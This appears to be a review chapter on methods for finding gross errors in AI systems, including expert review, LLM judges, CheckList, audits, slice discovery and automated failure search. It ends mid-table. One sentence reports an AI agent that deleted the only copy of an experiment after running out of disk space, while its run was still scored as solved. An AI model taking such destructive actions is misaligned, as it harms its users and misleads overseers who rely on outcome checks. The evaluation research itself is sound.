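Experts can recognise errors that nobody has written a rule for. In one example from biology, the model DeepECTransformer predicted the functions of 453 *E. coli* proteins that databases listed as unknown. The model had done well in the usual tests on held-out data. Its developers also tested three of the new predictions in the laboratory and reported that all three were right.

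Thomas (2025), in *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored*, describes how the errors were found. The model had assigned one of the three proteins, YciO, the same function as a related protein, TsaC. The microbiologist Valérie de Crécy-Lagard had studied both more than a decade earlier and knew that *E. coli* cannot live without TsaC even when it has YciO, so the two cannot do the same job.

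This led her and her colleagues to check every prediction against databases, published experiments and what biologists know about each protein's family. de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, sorted the 453 predictions as follows:

| Verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but already in the database | 136 |
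| Correct, but less precise than the existing entry | 27 |
| Correct and new to the database | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Contradicted by published evidence | 119 |
| Wrong: the same specific function repeated implausibly often | 126 |

In total, 245 predictions (54%) conflicted with the evidence. For example, the model labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, enzymes that help bacteria sense their surroundings. None of the 12 resembles any known family of histidine kinases, and experiments already supported a different function for eight of them. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suspect that the model defaults to labels common in its training data when it cannot tell functions apart.

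Not all 245 errors were gross. In 42 cases, the model gave a protein the function of a close relative, a mistake that conventional methods also often make. Even the YciO error was obvious only to someone who knew the earlier experiments. Simple rules would have made others easy to find, but it took biologists to see that these rules were needed. A list of molecules that *E. coli* does not make would have exposed the mycothiol prediction, and a count of repeated labels would have drawn attention to the histidine kinases.

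Expert review is slow, and experts do not always agree. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians who graded the same answers agreed 67% to 95% of the time, depending on the task. They should agree more often about gross errors, which by definition are obvious to a competent person.

### How often language models err as judges

To save experts' time, many testers ask a language model to decide whether an output is wrong. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* found that, on three of five tasks, the best of these judges agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. On a fourth task, on managing patients, the best model agreed with physicians 84% of the time, while physicians agreed with each other 95% of the time. The choice of judge can matter a lot. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with physicians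 68% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 did so only 28–30% of the time.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that a jury of models matched expert panels' scores of hospital diagnoses more closely than a second group of human experts did. The jury was also less likely to make a severe scoring error. However, the second group scored only 30 cases, while the jury scored 300.

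*Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that high agreement with people does not show which failures a judge misses. Researchers can measure those misses by planting errors and counting how many the judge finds. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) did so with unsafe medical actions. The best judges scored 0.81 for telling faulty cases from sound ones, and combining six judges raised this only to about 0.85. MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma model with medical training, did worse than the general version, especially on wrong doses.

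Even a good judge produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. If 1% of cases were faulty, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be real. A judge that flags 83% of faulty cases and 2.5% of sound ones would give about this result, with 83 correct warnings and about 248 false alarms in 10,000 cases. If 5% of cases were faulty, 63% of the warnings would be real. A model judge is therefore more useful in a targeted search, which raises the share of faulty cases, than on a random sample of everyday use.

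Some apparent false alarms turn out to be real errors that the researchers did not plant. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people rechecked 25 warnings that seemed to be false. They found that the judge had caught a different, real error in 22 cases. Two of the other warnings came from mistakes in the labels, and one was unclear.

AI judges do much worse on long tasks. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected 2,518 runs in which AI agents wrote software, operated computers or analysed scientific data. People marked the first mistake in each run. The best of six leading models found it in only 26.8% of the software runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs. Deciding whether a run had failed at all was easier, but every judge either flagged too many sound runs or missed too many failures. Checking only the final result could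 also miss a serious mistake. One agent that ran out of disk space deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, and its run still counted as solved. Rahman and colleagues then trained a small model to find mistakes, and it did better than all six.

Judges also differ in which kind of mistake they tend to make. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of the errors made by the three best small judges were wrong answers accepted as correct. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, the judge was too strict. It rejected answers that people considered correct in 10.8% of cases and accepted wrong ones in 0.9%. If a person will check the search's hits anyway, a strict judge is usually preferable, because the reviewer can dismiss a false alarm but will never see an error that the judge accepted.

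Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one judge made on medical test cases. Three language models repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. For the 12 errors the first judge was most confident about, they repeated it in 32 of 36 verdicts. A judge can also miss the same errors as the system it is judging. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT-based judge may rate GPT-written text highly because neither can recognise the errors in it. Testers should therefore also have people check a sample of the outputs that the judge accepts.

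### When an implausible output is correct

The main objection to all these methods is that an output can look absurd and still be right, especially if it draws on knowledge the reviewer lacks. Even the dose rule has exceptions. The kidneys clear much of a dose of furosemide, a drug that increases urine output, but it has to reach the inside of the kidney to work. Patients with poor kidney function therefore often need a higher dose. A tester who applied the rule to every drug that the kidneys clear would report some correct recommendations as gross errors. Model judges make similar mistakes. In *SLMJury*, they sometimes rejected correct solutions to competition mathematics problems because the notation or derivation was unusual, although algebra software confirmed the answers.

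Testers can start by asking what the output contradicts. When a chess engine beats grandmasters, a grandmaster's view that one of its moves is absurd is only weak evidence of an error. Very different scores for a position and its mirror image are strong evidence, because the scores should match however well the engine plays. Exact consistency checks are therefore least open to the objection that the system may be right and the tester wrong. Expert opinion is more open to it, unless the expert can cite a measurement or an established fact that rules out the output.

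If the output contradicts only an expectation, the tester needs new evidence, preferably from a source that does not depend on the reviewer's judgment. In chess, the tester can play the recommended move and check whether the engine still rates the position favourably. In science, new evidence usually requires an experiment, and the experiment has to test the right claim. The developers of DeepECTransformer found that YciO could carry out TsaC's reaction in a test tube. But according to de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues, it was about 20,000 times slower than TsaC under similar conditions, and experiments in living cells showed that it does not do TsaC's job there. The reviewers accepted the prediction for another of the three proteins, YgfF, as a success even though the database did not list it, because a separate classification of its protein family pointed to the same function as the laboratory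 test.

How far a tester should trust an implausible output depends on the system's record. After setting aside predictions that matched or loosely restated existing entries, de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues had 290 to examine. They confirmed three and found 245 to be wrong, or about 80 errors for every confirmed discovery. Given that record, a tester can reasonably presume that a surprising prediction is wrong until someone produces evidence for it. With a chess engine, the tester should presume that a surprising move is good until someone shows otherwise.

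Reviewers cannot settle every case. The third protein the developers tested, YjdM, also showed the predicted activity in a test tube, but other evidence suggests that *E. coli* does not use it that way. The reviewers marked it as uncertain, along with 41 others. Testers should also have an "uncertain" category, because a reviewer who can only choose between "correct" and "gross error" will have to guess in such cases, and the guesses will look like findings.

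## How do experts and existing data point to gross errors?

A tester who can recognise a gross error still has to decide which inputs to try. Experts can suggest some because they know which cases tend to cause trouble, and existing data from scored tests can suggest others by showing where the system went wrong.

### Error guessing and CheckList

Software testers have long used experience to choose inputs, a practice they call error guessing. The computer scientist Glenford Myers first described it in his 1979 book *The Art of Software Testing*, where he suggested trying zero and an empty input. A program that averages a list of numbers may handle every ordinary list and still crash on an empty one, because it divides by the number of items. Later authors published catalogues of common faults so that testers could pick a fault and work out which input would trigger it.

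A pharmacist could test a dose recommender in the same way, with records for a newborn, a patient on dialysis, and a patient whose weight is given in pounds. Such guesses take little effort, but the results depend heavily on the tester's skill, and the tester can't tell from a list of guesses what is missing.

CheckList makes such gaps easier to see. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for software that processes language. The tester draws a grid with a row for each capability the system should have, such as understanding negation, and a column for each of three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers. The other two types are consistency checks. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the output, and a directional expectation test changes it in a way that should move the output in a known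 direction.

Suppose a hospital wants to test a system that scores how urgent patients' messages are. Part of its grid might look like this:

| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "I have no chest pain and need a repeat prescription" is not urgent | "I have no fever" and "I do not have a fever" get the same score | Changing "I can breathe normally" to "I cannot breathe normally" raises the score |
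| Time | "I had a stroke ten years ago and need a repeat prescription" is not urgent | "At 3 pm" and "at 15:00" get the same score | Changing "chest pain last year" to "chest pain now" raises the score |
| Names | "My son Tom has swallowed bleach" is urgent | Replacing "Tom" with "Mohammed" leaves the score unchanged | (nothing to test) |

The tester can turn each sentence into a template and have a program fill in hundreds of names, symptoms and times.

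Ribeiro and colleagues applied the method to three tasks and found serious failures in both commercial systems and leading research models. A team responsible for a commercial sentiment analysis system, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, found new bugs even though it had already tested the system extensively. In another study, practitioners who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those who did not. Language models have improved greatly since then, but these two results are mainly about how people test. The grid does not remove the main limit of error guessing, because testers still have to specify their hypotheses ahead of time, as Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) point out in *BEHAVIORBOX*.

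### Failure reports from users

Users can describe failures that developers did not think of. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) studied a model that decides whether a person in a photo is wearing glasses. It was more than 99% accurate. They showed online workers photos that the model had got wrong, asked why it might have failed, and collected 163 short answers. Their software then mapped the terms in these answers, placing related terms such as "frames" and "rims" close together.

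Ten people with experience in machine learning used the map to look for patterns. Seven suggested that the model had trouble with thin, clear or missing rims, five blamed dark or tinted lenses, and four blamed covered eyes. One suspected that the model confused eyebrows with frames.

These suggestions still need testing, because the reports describe only failures. Many reports may mention clear frames because many people wear them, and the model may be right about most of those people. The workers' explanations can also be wrong. If the people with clear frames also wore their glasses low on the nose, the position could be the real cause. Cabrera and colleagues therefore let testers run the model on new photos of the same kind, or edit a photo, for example by darkening the clear frames, and see whether the answer changes. The researchers also retrained the model with about 670 extra photos,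 many of them from the suspected weak groups. This improved the model more than adding a similar number of other photos of people with and without glasses, which suggests at least some of the patterns were real.

The workers saw only photos that the researchers already knew to be misclassified, so the study shows that people can help explain failures, but not that they would notice them unprompted. To find unflagged failures before release, a developer would need trial users who understand both the input and the output. An image-captioning model in the same study often mentioned a nonexistent frisbee when captioning photos of standing dogs. Anyone can see that such a caption is wrong, but few people could spot an equally bad error in a financial forecast.

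### A hospital's own difficult cases

Medical experts can collect difficult cases before a hospital starts using a system. In *The Challenge Dataset*, Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues describe five steps for doing this. The hospital defines how it will use the system, chooses which kinds of difficult case to include, works out how many it needs, collects them and runs the system on them. The researchers tested four chest x-ray classifiers, one from an outside developer and three trained on public data, on 410 hand-picked images.

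The classifiers did worse than their developers had reported. Sensitivity, the share of real findings that a system detects, was 20.7% lower, and specificity, the share of images without a finding that it correctly clears, was 10.5% lower. The difficult cases may not explain the whole gap, since the images also came from a new site. Performance was even worse on critical findings and on unusual ones. Sanayei and colleagues summarise these results as 43.4% and 45.9%, which could be either the size of the fall or the remaining performance. The uncertainty intervals are very wide (27.4–59.8% and 23.1–68.7%), probably because each group contained few images.

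Experts then reviewed the results by hand and found failures that could have harmed patients. For example, a classifier missed pneumomediastinum, which is air that has leaked into the space between the lungs and can be a sign of a torn airway. Whether that was a gross error depends on how visible the air was.

The hospital needed only about 400 cases, 1% of the 40,000 it handles in a year. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* instead recommends a representative local sample for measuring overall performance, but adds that particularly challenging cases can show how a system fails.

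### The medical algorithmic audit

Collecting difficult cases is one part of a full audit. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a six-stage procedure that a developer or a hospital can follow. It adapts an earlier framework for auditing AI in general.

In the first stage, scoping, the auditors write down what the system is for, what effect it should have, and which outcomes are so severe that they should never occur. In the next stage, mapping, they trace how data reach the system and what staff do with its output, and list what could go wrong at each step. They rank these risks by how severe the harm would be, how often it would happen, and how likely staff are to notice in time.

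In an audit of a system that detects hip fractures, for example, the auditors scored the severity and frequency of failures from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant possible injury or death. A frequency of 4 meant several times a day, and 1 meant at most once in six months. They did not score how easily staff would notice each failure, because most of the failures were hard for staff to detect. Liu and colleagues warn that the combined score is only for setting priorities and does not measure safety.

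In the third stage, the auditors collect the test data, earlier evaluations and descriptions of the system. Developers rarely give outsiders access to a model's code and parameters. Liu and colleagues think that auditors can get most of the benefit of this access by running new cases through the system, so the procedure suits black boxes.

In the fourth stage, testing, the auditors examine every known missed case and false alarm for shared features. They also look for surprising errors, such as a fracture detector missing an extremely obvious fracture. This is the audit's most direct search for gross errors, and it needs no statistics because one such x-ray is enough to reveal one. The auditors then compare performance across patient groups and disease types, and may also alter inputs to try to make the system fail. Liu and colleagues treat weak performance in a group as a tentative finding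 that must be confirmed in a larger sample.

In the fifth stage, reflection, the auditors decide what to do about the risks. A developer can retrain the model or change the threshold at which it raises an alarm. A hospital can add human checks, limit the system's use or withdraw it. Finally, the auditors share a summary of the findings and plan the next audit.

*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) reports that the hip-fracture detector had an AUC of 0.994 on 400 x-rays, half of them with fractures, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. On 81 x-rays from Stanford University's hospital, its AUC was still 0.980. Standard testing would probably have stopped there. But the alarm threshold chosen in Adelaide, where the team had developed the system, gave a substantially different balance of missed fractures and false alarms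 at Stanford, which the AUC does not show. A radiologist also reviewed every error in the 400 x-rays, helped by heat maps of the areas that influenced the output. The audit found more errors in patients with abnormal bones, such as those with Paget's disease.

Hospitals still have little guidance on organising such audits. *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare* found no agreed rules on who should take part or how often audits should happen.

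### How slice discovery works

A radiologist can review the errors in 400 x-rays, but not in 400,000. Slice discovery programs take data that someone has already scored and search it for groups of cases with many errors. Some do not need a record of which group each case belongs to, so they could also expose hidden stratification.

One of the best known is Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues published in 2022. It works in three steps:

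1. It turns each case into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar cases get similar numbers. It uses CLIP, a model that gives images and phrases embeddings in the same space.
2. It clusters the cases by their embeddings together with the right answers and the system's answers. Each cluster should then contain cases that look alike and that the system got wrong in the same way.
3. It finds the phrases whose embeddings best match each cluster and offers them as a description.

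For example, given photos of pets, Domino might return a cluster of cats that the system labelled as dogs, described by the phrase "on grass". Domino needs only the inputs, the correct answers and the system's outputs, so it works on a black box.

A weakness of this approach is that a separate model writes the description, which may not reflect why the system failed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) gives an example in which Domino explained errors on a group of women with the word "man". The paper's own method, also called CB-SLICE, avoids this by using a concept bottleneck model, which first identifies the concepts that apply to an image, such as "blonde hair" or "heavy makeup", and then predicts its answer from those concepts alone.

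To find the concepts behind a model's errors, CB-SLICE takes each wrong answer, switches one concept at a time on or off, and measures how much the output changes. It keeps the concepts with the largest effect and clusters the wrong cases by the model's scores for those concepts. It then describes each cluster by the concepts that most determine which cases belong to it.

To compare methods, researchers use datasets with known weak groups. For each weak group, they take the best-matching cluster and calculate what fraction of its ten most typical cases belong to the group. A score of 1 means that all ten do. The table gives the average scores that Konforti and colleagues report for one version of their concept model. The "similarity only" column gives the scores for a simple clustering method that ignores errors.

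| Task | Known weak groups | Similarity only | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird or water bird | Land birds on water, water birds on land | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Man or woman | Blond men, women with heavy makeup | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Cat or dog | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Sum of two digits | Pairs of ones not coloured red, pairs of twos | 0.08 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

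Judging a cluster by its ten most typical cases can overstate how much of it belongs to a known weak group. In the bird task, only 24% of all cases in Domino's matching clusters belonged to the known weak groups, compared with 76% for CB-SLICE.

CB-SLICE also found a failure that nobody had planted. When the right-hand digit was a 3, the model sometimes read it as a 2, so it gave a sum of 5 instead of 6. If the 3 was clearly written, that would be a gross error. But CB-SLICE works only on concept bottleneck models, and somebody has to supply the list of concepts. A tester who can see only a system's inputs and outputs cannot apply it directly.

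Scores also depend strongly on the data. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) list a perfect score of 1.00 for Domino on the bird task, but only 0.24 to 0.27 on a harder collection of images. One likely reason for Domino's lower bird score in the CB-SLICE study is that Konforti and colleagues searched data in which the weak groups were as rare as in the training set, which is closer to what a tester would face in practice.

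GH-ESD looks for errors in object detection, where a system has to find each car or bicycle in a picture. A language model proposes conditions that might cause failures, such as "bicycle at night". Another model scores how well each object fits each condition, and GH-ESD keeps a condition only if errors become more common as the fit improves. It kept rubbish containers that look like trucks but rejected very distant cars, because errors on those cars showed no consistent trend. On 21 weak groups defined by experts, it scored 0.73, against 0.63 for the best earlier method.

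Similar programs exist for text. The one by Tjuatja and Neubig compares two language models and finds kinds of words that one predicts better than the other, such as archaic spellings. This doesn't require defining a wrong answer, but a difference between the models doesn't necessarily mean that either has made an error.

### Why the worst slice may be chance

A program that compares many groups will usually find one that looks bad. Suppose a system gets 40 of 100 test cases wrong, and a tester labels the cases with 40 properties. Each property applies to half the cases, and none has anything to do with the errors. For any one property, the chance that the error rates of the two halves differ by at least 20 percentage points is about 6.6%. If the properties are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of the 40 shows such a gap is

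1 − (1 − 0.066)^40 ≈ 0.93.

The tester will therefore almost certainly have a "weak slice" to report, and its gap will exaggerate any real effect, because the tester picked the slice for its large gap. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) gives an example from a test of questions about documents. In one half of the data, error rates differed by 36 points between documents with many and with few phrases naming people, places and the like. In the other half, the gap was only 5 points.

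Their procedure, JANUS, is meant to filter out such patterns. The tester first fixes a list of yes/no properties without looking at the errors JANUS will analyse, and splits the test cases at random into a discovery set and a held-out set. For each property, JANUS calculates the gap in the discovery set, which is the error rate of cases with the property minus the error rate of cases without it.

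JANUS then creates decoys by shuffling a property's yes/no labels among the cases. This keeps the group sizes the same but makes any connection with the errors accidental. The gaps across many decoys show how large a gap chance can produce.

Let *L* be the number of real properties and *K* the number of decoys. For a possible threshold *t*, let *R* be the number of real properties with a gap of at least *t* in either direction, and *D* the number of decoys with such a gap. JANUS picks the lowest threshold at which

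(*L*/*K*) × *D*/*R* ≤ 0.10.

The left side estimates what share of the selected properties meet the threshold by chance. Suppose that 6 of 10 real properties and 10 of 200 decoys have gaps of at least 25 points. Chance alone would produce about 10 × 10/200 = 0.5 such properties, which is about 8% of the 6 selected, so the 25-point threshold is acceptable.

Finally, JANUS checks the selected properties on the held-out cases. It confirms a pattern only if the same group still has more errors, the gap is at least 10 points, and both groups are large enough.

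### What JANUS found and what it would miss

Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on a test in which they had deliberately made some questions harder. In each of 160 questions, they asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to find a renewal code in a set of linked tables. The harder questions needed three lookups to get from a project to its code, and the others needed one. The model answered 102 correctly. Its error rate was 65% on the three-lookup questions and 7.5% on the others. In several cases it returned a code from an intermediate table, as if it had stopped too early.

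JANUS confirmed six patterns. Five involved the long chain of lookups, so they amount to one finding. In the sixth, the model made fewer errors when the rows it needed were near the end of the tables.

The researchers then used samples from two public benchmarks of questions about documents, MuSiQue and LongBench v2. The model got 44% of the MuSiQue questions and 51% of the LongBench questions wrong, but JANUS confirmed no patterns in either. SliceLine, a program that searches for groups with high error rates, did return some, including a LongBench group in which the model got 93% of the questions wrong. Without a further check, a tester might have reported that group as a discovery.

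Repantis and colleagues also measured how often JANUS reports false patterns and how often it misses real ones. To count false reports, they shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so any remaining pattern was accidental. To count missed patterns, they simulated tests of the same size in which one property raised the error rate.

| Test | Questions | Properties | Confirmed patterns | Chance of a false report when no pattern exists | Chance of confirming a real gap of 5 points | 10 points | 15 points |
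|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 160 | 10 | 6 | 3.3% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| MuSiQue | 150 | 7 | 0 | 2.6% | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% |
| LongBench v2 | 115 | 41 | 0 | 8.5% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% |

A real gap of 15 points would therefore go unconfirmed at least nine times out of ten. The gap would have to be 36 to 37 points in the first two tests, and 46 to 47 in LongBench, to have about an 80% chance of being confirmed. The lack of confirmed patterns in the benchmarks is therefore only weak evidence about whether moderate weaknesses exist.

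The held-out check lowered the chance of a false report on LongBench from 23.0% to 8.5%. The decoys have no clear advantage over standard statistics. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a common correction for testing many hypotheses, selected the same six patterns and none on the benchmarks. With the same held-out check, its chance of a false report was at most 1.6% in each of the three tests. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 lowered JANUS's chance of a false report on LongBench to 3.7%. A tester could reasonably use the standard correction and keep the held-out check.

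All these simulations assume that errors are common, but a test may contain only two or three gross errors. Whether those form a pattern depends on how specific their shared property is. The chance that two gross errors both fall by accident in a particular half of the cases is one in four. The chance that three all come by accident from a scanner that supplied 2% of the images is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. Even a tester who tried 1,000 properties that specific would have less than a 1% chance of seeing such a coincidence.

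### What experts and data each miss

Experts can test only for failures they imagine, and the cases they find difficult may not be the ones that are difficult for the system. Liu and colleagues note that 60–70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception, such as when a radiologist does not search the whole image or stops after finding one abnormality. An AI system does not make errors for these reasons. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, models even tended to do worst on the questions that people found easiest. An expert who collects only cases that other experts find difficult may therefore miss easy cases that the system gets wrong.

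Data methods depend less on imagination, but they cannot find failures on inputs that are missing from the data. Even a few examples may not be enough. GH-ESD was inconclusive on cars largely hidden by trees because it had too few examples of them. JANUS had to drop one property in MuSiQue because all but nine of the 150 questions had it. JANUS also tests only the properties on its list, so someone or something still has to propose the right one.

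Zhang and colleagues compared the two sources of ideas. Their program scored 0.62 using only conditions that a language model had proposed from general knowledge of the task, 0.21 using only conditions drawn from the images, and 0.73 using both. Only 14% of the patterns overlapped, so each source supplied patterns that the other did not. However, the comparison may favour general knowledge, because three researchers had defined the weak groups after studying the errors. The groups were therefore ones that people could recognise and describe, and a program could get no credit for finding a pattern that the researchers had overlooked.

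Each approach can supply what the other lacks. If a program finds a cluster of missed fractures, a radiologist can look at the x-rays and may recognise Paget's disease. The hospital can then take 50 more x-rays of patients with the disease from its archive and run the system on them. If the system misses several obvious fractures, the weakness is real, because these x-rays were not part of the cluster chosen for looking worst. If it misses none, then by the rule of three, the failure rate in these patients could still be up to 6%. For conditions too rare to appear in any archive, the tester has to create new inputs.

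## How do automated searches create inputs that make a system fail?

A search program can create new inputs automatically and use each result to decide what to try next.

### Search as an optimisation problem

Let *x* be an input, and let *s*(*x*) be a failure score, which rises as the system comes closer to failing on *x*. The search program tries to

maximise *s*(*x*), subject to *x* ∈ *R*,

where *R* is the set of realistic inputs. It works in a loop. The program proposes an input, runs the system on it and scores the result. If the score has improved, it keeps the input and changes it further. Otherwise it goes back to the previous input and tries a different change.

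Suppose a developer tests a self-driving car in a simulator. The car approaches a crossing at 25 miles per hour, and a pedestrian steps into the road. The program can vary the car's distance at that moment and the amount of glare on its camera. The failure score is the smallest gap between car and pedestrian, with a minus sign in front so that a smaller gap scores higher. A short search might look like this:

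| Run | Distance when the pedestrian steps out | Glare | Smallest gap | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 m | 20% | 6.0 m | Start here |
| 2 | 30 m | 20% | 3.5 m | Keep |
| 3 | 30 m | 10% | 4.2 m | Go back to run 2 |
| 4 | 30 m | 40% | 1.9 m | Keep |
| 5 | 25 m | 40% | 0 m (collision) | Report |

On a dry road, an attentive driver can stop from 25 miles per hour in less than 25 metres, so the collision is the car's fault.

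The gaps in the first four runs showed which changes made the situation more dangerous, even though none of those runs was a failure. Random testing doesn't use this information. Suppose the simulator has three settings with 100 possible values each, and only one of the million combinations causes a collision. Random testing would need about a million runs on average to find it. If the gap always shrinks as a setting moves towards its dangerous value, the program can try all 100 values of one setting, keep the value that gives the smallest gap, and then do the same for the other two settings, finding the collision within 300 runs.

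In real systems, a search can get stuck on a near miss that every small change makes safer, even though a collision exists elsewhere, so many programs also restart from new inputs or make random jumps. The score must also be graded. If the simulator reports only "collision" or "no collision", the 999,999 safe combinations all get the same score, and the search does no better than random testing. For systems without a natural measure of distance to failure, the score can be the size of a violation in a consistency check, or the probability that a judge model assigns to "wrong".

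### Mutation and difference-seeking search

Software testers have long used fuzzing, in which a program makes random changes (mutations) to ordinary inputs and watches for failures. *RobOT* (2021) describes a version for neural networks called DeepHunter. DeepHunter picks ordinary inputs at random, mutates them, and uses the number of artificial neurons they activate to gauge which parts of the network the tests have reached.

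DeepXplore, an early and influential tool, looks for inputs on which similar networks disagree. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, start with an input to which all the networks give the same label *c*, such as a photo that they all label "car". The program picks one network, *j*, and changes the photo to increase

Σ *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] − *λ* × *F*ⱼ(*x*)[*c*],

where *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] is the probability that network *k* gives to label *c*, the sum covers every network except *j*, and *λ* sets the balance between the two parts. The score rises when the other networks become surer that the photo shows a car and network *j* becomes less sure. The program stops when network *j* gives a different label from the rest. DeepXplore also rewards inputs that activate neurons which earlier tests left inactive.

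DeepXplore chooses each change by calculating how every pixel affects the score. This calculation requires the networks' parameters, so it doesn't work on a black-box system. A tester without the parameters can still look for disagreements, but has to find useful changes by trial and error, which takes many more runs.

Pei and colleagues used DeepXplore to test 15 networks, three for each of five tasks, starting from 2,000 ordinary inputs. It found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network, taking about a second on average to find each one on a laptop. The three networks that read handwritten digits had scored 98–99% on their normal test, yet DeepXplore found at least 827 disagreements for each. One driving network correctly steered left on a bend but steered right, into the guardrail, when DeepXplore darkened the image slightly.

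These networks are now old, but the method's limits still apply. DeepXplore can't find a mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues thought such mistakes unlikely because developers usually train their networks independently, but after Opper's car-wash test this looks too optimistic for language models. The search also works poorly when networks are nearly identical. It found no disagreement within 1,000 steps between two digit readers whose training sets differed by one image out of 60,000. When the sets differed by 10,000 images, it took about 257 steps on average to find one.

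A large number of disagreements can also be misleading, because tiny changes to one failing image produce many more failures with the same cause. Rewarding newly activated neurons helped a little. In three trials, it increased the average difference between failing images and their originals by 7–30%, but the program found 10–14% fewer failing images.

### The most likely path to a failure

Some failures depend on a sequence of events. Adaptive stress testing searches a simulator for the most likely sequence that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

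At each moment *t*, the search program chooses a disturbance *xₜ*, such as a turn by one of the pilots. A statistical model built from US radar data gives the likelihood *p*(*xₜ* | *sₜ*) of that disturbance in the current situation *sₜ*. The program tries to

maximise *p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … , subject to the sequence ending in a failure.

It learns by trial and error from a reward with three parts:

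- At each step, it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's likelihood, so unlikely events lower the total. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods.
- If the sequence ends in a failure, it receives a bonus.
- If the sequence ends safely, it receives a penalty equal to the smallest distance between the aircraft. This guides the search before it has found any failure.

The method suits black-box systems. Lee and colleagues had ACAS X only as compiled software and could not see its internal state. Their program controlled the seeds, the numbers that determine a simulator's random events. It could return to an earlier moment by replaying the same seeds, then try a different continuation. Most of its runs followed continuations that had earned high rewards, but some followed ones it had rarely tried.

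Lee and colleagues counted it as a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found such near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random sampling with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters.

The near-collisions often depended on timing. In one, the two aircraft swapped altitudes during the five seconds that a simulated pilot took to respond, so the pilot who had been told to climb started from below the other aircraft. The clearest fault appeared with three aircraft, when ACAS X sometimes gave all three the same climb rate and they kept converging without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

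The researchers also searched for encounters that ended in a near-collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS, the older system it was due to replace, and for the reverse. Searching equally hard in both directions is fairer than collecting one system's failures and trying them on its competitor. From 2,700 starting situations in each direction, they found 28 near-collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 only with TCAS. Large random simulations also favoured ACAS X, with 17–54% fewer near-collisions.

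Other researchers have used the method on flight computers and cars. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes a predicted turn that continued about three nautical miles past where it should have ended. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Koren, Alsaif and colleagues simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, with a program controlling the pedestrians and the errors in the car's sensors. The program found collisions in all three scenarios.

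Only one of these collisions was useful to the car's developer, because the pedestrian was to blame in the other two. In that one, the car was at fault because it ignored people until they stepped into the road, which left it very little time to brake. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, but this requires a formal definition of blame that a program can apply.

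The choice of search program also affected how much simulation the search required. A neural network that learned to choose the disturbances needed at most a million simulator steps per scenario. The method Lee and colleagues had used needed between 1.85 million and 1.6 billion, allowing for 100 repeat runs because single runs were unreliable.

### Learning from weaker versions of a system

Sometimes a tester has no measure of how close the system came to failing. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid trained to stay standing and a simulated car trained to drive around a track, and recorded only whether the humanoid fell or the car hit a wall. The typical humanoid fell about once in 110,000 runs, which gave far too few falls to learn from.

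To get enough failures to study, the researchers used records from training, when earlier versions of the same system failed much more often. Suppose an early version falls from one starting position in 100 and the final version from one in 100,000. The same number of runs of the early version then gives 1,000 times as many falls. The researchers trained a neural network on these records to predict the chance of failure from the starting position and the stage of training. The predicted chance may be much too high for the final version, but the search only needs the predictions to rank starting positions correctly by risk.

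The search then draws many starting positions from the normal range, runs the system only on the position with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the system fails. The table gives the median results for five versions of each system.

| | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to the first failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
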